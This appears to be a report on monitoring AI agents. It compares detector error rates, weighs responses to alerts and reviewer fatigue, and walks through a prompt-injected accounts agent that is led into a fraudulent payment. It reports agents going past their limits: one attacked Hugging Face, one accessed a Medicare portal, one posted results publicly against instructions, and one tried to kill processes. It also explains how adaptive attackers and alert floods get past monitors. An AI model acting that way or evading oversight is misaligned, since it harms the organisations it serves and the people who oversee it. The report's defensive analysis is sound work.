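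| One-action monitor, threshold 0.5 | 28% | 12% (attack succeeded) | Run | Coding tasks, 50 harmless and 50 attacked | Hagag and colleagues |
| StepGuard | 24% | 12% | Run | 100 human-checked runs | Zheng and colleagues |
| MELON | 9.3% | 0.24% (attack succeeded) | Run | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Zhu and colleagues |
| PromptGuard 2 | 1% | 2.5% | Text input | Private English test | Meta |
| PromptGuard 2, larger version | 1% | 30.6% | Tool result | AgentDojo | Liu |
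| Monitor judging actions from the whole conversation | Up to 10% | 0.3% | Run | Simulated injections | Pramod and colleagues |
| Five approval rules | 29.3% | 29.9% | Run | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Kekatos and colleagues |
| GuardianAgentBench guardrail | 0.5% (success became failure) | 80.1% (failure not repaired) | Scenario | 580 scenarios, mostly without attacks | Naik and colleagues |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | About 7% | 6.7% | Run | Simulated purchasing agent | Liu, Ruan and colleagues |
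| Skynet | 0.9% | 10.6% | Run | Runs from four datasets | Zhang and colleagues |
| Behavioural features and order of tools | 4.5% | 31.8% | Run | Synthetic runs, familiar tools | Abbasi and colleagues |
| Error-counting rule | 3.5% | 96.8% | Run | 374 tasks with a planted wrong argument | Gurram |
| DynaTrust | 2.2% | 7.6% | Task | Programming tasks in four frameworks | Li and colleagues |
| A-Trust | 6.7–9.6% | 10–23% | Message | Questions and programming tasks | He and colleagues |

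These detectors can't be ranked by their percentages because they are not all measured on the same basis. The Claude Code classifier has the lowest false-positive rate in the table, but that rate is per tool call, while Skynet's 0.9% is per run. If an agent made 50 checked calls per run and the errors were independent, the Claude Code classifier would wrongly block at least one call in about 18% of harmless runs.

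A miss also means different things in different rows. MELON's 0.24% is the share of attempted attacks that succeeded. Without any defence, 16% succeeded, so a monitor that never raised an alert would appear to miss only 16%. The approval rules' 29.9% counts only attacks that had already worked on the undefended agent, which is a harder test. GuardianAgentBench mostly measures ordinary mistakes, and its guardrail must repair them as well as detect them.

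The harmless cases differ in difficulty too. In half of StepGuard's safe runs, the agent was exposed to an attack but didn't carry it out, and Abbasi and colleagues wrote 27% of their harmless runs to look suspicious. TraceAegis was tested on normal runs of a simulated agent with a narrow job. If the detectors were tested on each other's test sets, their false-positive rates might change by more than they now differ.

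Most of the figures also come from the people who built the detector. Only one row, Liu's result for PromptGuard 2, comes from an outsider testing another group's finished product. The miss rate in that test was about twelve times the one Meta reported. The two tests used different kinds of text, so Meta's figure may still be correct, but a company's own results could be far from a developer's. The table is better used to choose a few candidates, which the company can then compare on its own four kinds of run.

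### Attackers who adapt

All of these miss rates come from attacks that were fixed before the test or were not adapted to the monitor being tested. Liu cites research in which defences that had done well against fixed attacks failed once attackers adapted to them.

A miss rate on fixed attacks is therefore a lower bound on what a capable attacker could achieve, because the attacker can always use whichever test attack works best. Suppose a test contains ten kinds of fraud in equal numbers, and the monitor always catches nine kinds and always misses the tenth. The measured miss rate is 10%, but an attacker who finds the tenth kind and uses only that will get past the monitor every time, and one who invents an eleventh may do the same. False-positive rates don't have this problem because they depend on the company's ordinary work, not on the attacker's choices.

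## Acting on an alert, and how long detection has taken in practice

Every monitor raises some false alarms and misses some attacks, so a company has to decide beforehand what each alert will trigger. Shutting down the accounts agent on every alert would delay payments to suppliers because of an oddly worded invoice, while only logging the alerts would let the fraudulent payment leave the bank before anyone read them.

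### Responses from a log entry to a rollback

| Response | Effect on the accounts agent | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The agent continues, and staff can read the alert later | Almost none |
| Ask the agent to reconsider | The software returns the call with a reason, and the agent tries again | A few seconds and some tokens |
| Require approval | The software holds one call until an employee decides | One late edit or payment |
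| Remove a permission | The agent keeps working but can't edit supplier records | Some tasks stay unfinished |
| Pause | The run stops, with its memory and trace intact | The whole run is late |
| Isolate | The software cuts the agent off from its tools, shared memory and other agents | All work that depends on the agent stops |
| Roll back | The software restores the records that the agent changed | Legitimate changes may disappear |

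Asking the agent to reconsider suits accidental mistakes, such as swapping two digits in an invoice number. A hijacked agent may propose the same edit again, so the software should respond more strongly the second time.

Removing a permission stops one kind of harm while letting the agent continue its other work. OWASP recommends downgrading a suspicious agent's permissions until someone has reviewed the anomaly. The company should set a deadline for that review, because otherwise a false alarm will indefinitely block the tasks that need those permissions.

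Isolation is more disruptive, but it can be limited to one agent. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Jared Phipps of JetStream Security, which sells software for governing agents, compares stopping a whole system to closing an assembly plant because one machine has a fault. JetStream's product isolates and restarts only the faulty agent. OWASP advises also isolating the agent's memory and message history, so that other agents can't read false information stored there. A trust score can take many rounds to trigger isolation, but a company can also isolate an agent after one strong alert.

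Rolling back the company's whole supplier database to its 9:59 state would also erase every legitimate edit made since then. If each edit carries the identifier of the run that made it, the software can reverse only the edits from the manipulated run.

Some actions have effects that a rollback can't undo. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but also posted them on a public GitHub page. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already read it, and they used the method in their own work.

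### Choosing a response

The right response depends on how likely the alert is to be correct and how much harm the response would prevent. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is correct, *L* the loss that the response would prevent, and *C* the cost of the response. The response is worthwhile on average when:

*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose the fraudulent payment is for $8,000. Holding it while an employee phones the supplier costs $20, so a hold is worthwhile if *p* is above 20 / 8,000, or 0.25%. Stopping the weekly payment run costs $2,000 in late fees and staff time, so *p* would have to be above 25%. The monitor with a 0.1% false-positive rate in the earlier example had a precision of 8.3% because attacks were rare, so its alerts would justify holding the payment but not stopping the run.

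*L* depends on whether the action can be reversed. If the agent writes a doubtful note that the company could correct later for $15, a $20 check costs more than it saves, even if the alert is certain to be right. The company can instead log the alert and label the note as unverified.

The company has to estimate *p* from past alerts of the same kind, because a suspicion score is not a probability, and with few past alerts the estimate will be rough. The error hardly matters when deciding on the hold, which is worthwhile over a very wide range of *p*, but it matters a good deal when deciding whether to stop the run.

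For the accounts agent, a weak alert might come from an unusual number of tool calls, and a strong one from an account number that appears only in an outside email and conflicts with the supplier's file.

| Agent's action | Can the company undo it? | Weak alert | Strong alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a search | Nothing to undo | Log | Ask the agent to reconsider, then pause |
| Saves a note about a supplier | Yes, if it can find every run that read the note | Log, and label the note | Restore the old note and pause runs that used it |
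| Edits bank details | Yes, until the next payment | Require approval | Block the edit and remove the permission |
| Adds a payment to the five o'clock batch | Yes, until five | Require approval | Withdraw the payment and pause the run |
| Sends an instant transfer | Rarely | Require approval | Block the transfer and isolate the agent |
| Emails payroll data to an outsider | No | Require approval | Block the email and isolate the agent |

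For the last two actions, the check has to happen before the call runs.

### Responding to the furniture supplier's email

Suppose the agent proposes the fraudulent edit at 10:00. A rule flags the edit because the new account number comes only from an email, so the software blocks it and removes the agent's permission to change supplier records for the rest of the run. The agent can still look up invoices and prepare payments to accounts on file.

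An employee then phones the supplier at the number in the company's file, not the one in the email. If the supplier has changed banks, the employee approves this edit with this account number, restores the permission and marks the alert as false. That mark improves the company's next estimate of *p*.

If the supplier knows nothing about a change, the employee pauses the run and saves a copy of its trace and memory for the investigation. The company quarantines the email, and staff search all earlier runs for the account number in case another agent has already paid it. They then start a new run for the remaining invoices, so one fraudulent email delays payments to the other suppliers by perhaps an hour.

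An alert like this should go to someone who knows the work. Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report, as quoted in Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*, recommends that no organisation run an agent "without a human to answer for it". For the accounts agent, this person could be the finance manager, with a deputy for nights and holidays. If neither replies in time, the software should keep holding the payment.

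### Ten hours of review a day

Suppose the company's monitors send 100 alerts a day to people. A reviewer needs six minutes for each one to read the trace, check the supplier's file and record a decision:

100 × 6 minutes = 600 minutes = 10 hours

One person working eight hours can review 80 alerts, which leaves 20 unreviewed each day. After a five-day week the backlog is 100 alerts, or another ten hours of work. A second reviewer would clear it, but at a precision of 8.3% the two would spend more than nine of every ten hours of review on false alarms.

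The order of the queue also affects losses. If a reviewer starts at 10:00 and an alert about a payment is 75th in line, the reviewer reaches it at about 17:24, after the bank's 17:00 batch has gone. Sorting the queue by deadline and possible loss would move the alert up, and a hold would keep the payment out of the batch wherever the alert is in the queue.

Grouping related alerts can save more time than hiring more reviewers. One supplier's strange invoice format might trigger alerts at several steps and in several runs. If 100 alerts take ten hours to review individually, but come from 30 causes that take ten minutes each, grouping them cuts the work to five hours. The reviewer also sees the whole pattern, which makes real fraud easier to recognise.

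### Alert fatigue

Reviewers who see mostly false alarms come to expect them and look less closely at each alert, which lowers the recall of the whole system. If the monitor flags 90% of attacks and the reviewer recognises 60% of those, the company stops 54% of attacks (0.90 × 0.60).

Anthropic's paid testers did much worse than 60%, approving most of the dangerous commands they met among routine requests. But nothing marked those commands as suspicious. People would probably take more care after an alert, at least for the first few of the day.

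Attackers can also exploit fatigue. OWASP lists this as T10, "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", which covers attacks on reviewers' limited attention and on the interfaces they use to supervise agents. In its scenarios, attackers overload reviewers with tasks and artificial deadlines, obscure the information they need, or create so many inconsistencies that reviewers stop trusting the system, and the expected result is a rushed approval.

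OWASP recommends automating low-risk approvals, limiting the number of notifications, spreading the work across reviewers and giving them short AI-written explanations. The arithmetic above supports automating low-risk approvals and spreading the work. Limiting notifications is riskier, because a flood of minor alerts could use up the limit before the important one arrives. For the accounts agent, the limit should apply only to alerts about reversible actions, and the software should also alert reviewers to any sudden flood.

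Hostile text in the trace could influence these explanations, so reviewers should also see a few facts that ordinary software has computed, such as the old account number, the new one and the source of each.

A company can measure its reviewers much as it measures its monitors. If it adds two test alerts a day that each contain a known fraud, after 20 working days it will know how many of the 40 the reviewers caught. OWASP also advises logging every case where a person overrules the AI, and flagging risky requests that someone first refuses and later approves under suspicious conditions.

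According to Mondaq, Microsoft's report calls overreliance on human review "a systemic risk", partly because the system under attack often decides when to request human approval. If the accounts agent chose which payments needed approval, a manipulated agent might never request it. Separate software therefore has to make that decision.

### What a 7% alert rate means

Codenotary says its AgentMon product monitors more than three million agent interactions a day on business customers' live systems, and that about 7% of them trigger a detection, Techzine reports. That is about 210,000 detections a day. If each took six minutes to review, a day's detections would take 21,000 hours, or 2,625 people working eight hours each.

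The detections range from exposed passwords and signs of prompt injection to unusual retries, runaway loops and heavy token use. Codenotary attributes most of them to unexpected behaviour within legitimate work, not to outside attacks. The 7% could include both an agent that retries a call eleven times during a bank outage and one that leaks medical records.

An alert rate combines correct and false alerts. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

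alert rate = *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)

Many combinations of the three give 7%. These hypothetical monitors each raise 70,000 alerts in a million interactions:

| Harmful interactions | Correct alerts | False alerts | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70,000 | 70,000 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 61,000 | 90% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| 100 | 0 | 70,000 | 0% | 7.0% | 0% |

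The first monitor is perfect and the third is useless. To tell which Codenotary's product resembles, a customer would need to know how many of the 210,000 detections people had confirmed, and how many harmful interactions raised no alert. Techzine's article gives neither number. A vendor also has some interest in a high rate, because it makes agents look dangerous and the product necessary.

Comparisons with other vendors are also difficult. Snowflake flags fewer than 0.2% of its internal traces for dangerous activity, while Codenotary counts interactions and includes operational problems. If a run had 20 interactions and detections were independent, a rate of 7% per interaction would mean at least one detection in about 77% of runs.

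### Microsoft's Guardian Agents

On October 19, 2026, Microsoft announced Guardian Agents, an extension of Project Perception, the security system built from AI agents that it had introduced in July. Microsoft argues that security staff can't check every alert once a company has thousands or hundreds of thousands of agents, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026). People would set the policies and approval conditions, and Guardian Agents would take over much of the continuous monitoring and response.

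Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (2026) describes a component named Dynamic Agent Risk, which combines signals from identity systems, devices, networks, data stores and the agent's own activity. It estimates risk from what the agent can reach, how much damage it could do and whether its actions are drifting from what the user or organisation intended, and updates the estimate as the agent works. When the estimated risk rises, Guardian Agents investigate the cause and recommend or apply a restriction.

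The restrictions depend on the level of risk. The system can block an agent from writing data but let it keep reading, narrow the data it can reach, restrict its network connections, shorten the time it has access or require a person's approval. At the highest risk, it can isolate or stop the agent. In Microsoft's example, an agent that processes expenses encounters suspicious instructions and attempts an unrelated action. The system removes the agent's permission to approve expenses but still lets it review them.

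The accounts agent could lose its permission to edit supplier records in the same way. But the furniture supplier fraud involves no unrelated action, so the risk estimate would probably stay low unless the system also checked where the account number came from.

Microsoft places the controls outside the model they restrict. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools* quotes a post in which Microsoft vice president Nadim Abdo writes that "we should not ask a model to be its own security authority". Keeping the controls separate protects the permissions from a hijacked agent, but hostile text could still mislead a Guardian Agent, as it can any watchdog agent. A company could limit the damage by letting Guardian Agents apply only restrictions that are easy to undo, such as a hold or a temporary loss of write access, and leaving rollbacks to people.

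Accounts of the launch differ on how closely the monitoring agents watch other agents. According to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*, the monitoring agents supervise every action of every agent in real time. Help Net Security makes the weaker claim that they respond as activity and risk change. A buyer would need to know whether the system holds a payment until it has assessed the risk, or updates its risk estimate a few seconds after the payment goes through.

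None of these articles gives a detection rate, false-positive rate or response time for Guardian Agents. Microsoft says it drew on experience with hundreds of thousands of its own agents. That experience may have shaped the design, but it doesn't show how well the design works.

Parts of the wider system became generally available in November. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, lists four agents for defenders and one that looks for weaknesses. The four defensive agents sort alerts, investigate attacks, write detection rules and supply threat information, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more*. Automated responses can start when an incident meets conditions the customer has set, but the customer's staff must approve high-impact ones.

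Speed is the main argument for automating the first response. Microsoft (2026), in *What's new with Microsoft Perception at Ignite 2026*, compares a phishing campaign that took about fourteen days with similar recent activity that took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. A reviewer with a ten-hour queue might not open the first alert until after such a campaign had ended. AWS also argues for tiered automated responses.

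### Detection delays in 2026

Detection took much longer in two incidents at OpenAI than the seconds or minutes for which most monitors are designed. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on July 20, nine days after it began, and then moved to contain them.

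The second delay was longer, between 44 and 74 days. OpenAI learned in August of access to an Australian Medicare portal that had occurred on June 18.

Two cases can't establish a typical delay. These became known because they were serious, and an incident that a monitor stops within a minute seldom makes the news. The dates also mark when OpenAI understood its connection to each incident, which can be later than the first sign of trouble. Still, OpenAI has far more expertise than most of its customers, and it took days to understand the connection in one case and weeks in the other.

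For the accounts agent, a nine-day delay would allow one or two more weekly payment runs. With a delay of 44 to 74 days, the company might pay the fraudulent account for one or two further monthly invoices, and many other runs could have read the false note by then. Whoever investigates a late alert therefore has to start with the first run that used the account number, which could be long before the run that triggered the alert. This requires the logs from that first run, so the company should keep its logs for several months.

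Finding an incident is also quicker than working out its effects. IT Brew reports a survey by WanAware, a monitoring vendor, in which nine in ten IT leaders said they could find rogue agents but only 26% thought they could measure the impact within minutes. The leaders were rating their own abilities, so the true share may be lower. The run identifiers that make selective rollback possible would also help teams measure the impact faster.

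### OpenAI's monitor for long runs

OpenAI had meanwhile changed how it monitors agents that work for hours or days. Its July 20 post describes limited internal use of a model designed for very long tasks. The model took unwanted actions that earlier tests hadn't caught, and OpenAI paused access to it. The post doesn't give the dates when the actions occurred or when staff noticed them, so readers can't calculate the detection delay from it.

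Some of these actions looked acceptable individually, so OpenAI built a monitor that checks the whole trace as it grows for signs that the agent is working around a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the trace and can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs and wrote new tests based on the failures.

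To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low-severity. It then restored limited access.

This is encouraging but hard to weigh, because OpenAI gives no counts. The replayed tasks came from known failures, and OpenAI had used observed failures to improve the system, so new kinds of failure might be harder to catch. The model also doesn't always repeat the same action in a replay, so some apparent successes could be runs in which it behaved differently.

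The severity ratings may depend partly on luck. In one missed case, the agent issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on a machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. A company that tests its own monitor should rate such an action by what it would have done if it had succeeded.

The replay also used only tasks that had gone wrong, so it couldn't measure how often the monitor interrupts harmless work. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since tuned the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. This suggests that false alarms were common enough to be a problem.

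OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. That is a short period, given that OpenAI took at least six weeks to learn of the Medicare access.

The user who set the task can often recognise a false alarm at once, which is a reason to let them decide whether to continue. But they also want the task finished. An employee waiting for the accounts agent to complete the weekly payments might dismiss an alert about the furniture supplier to meet the five o'clock deadline. Alerts about edits to bank details should go to a second employee with no deadline.
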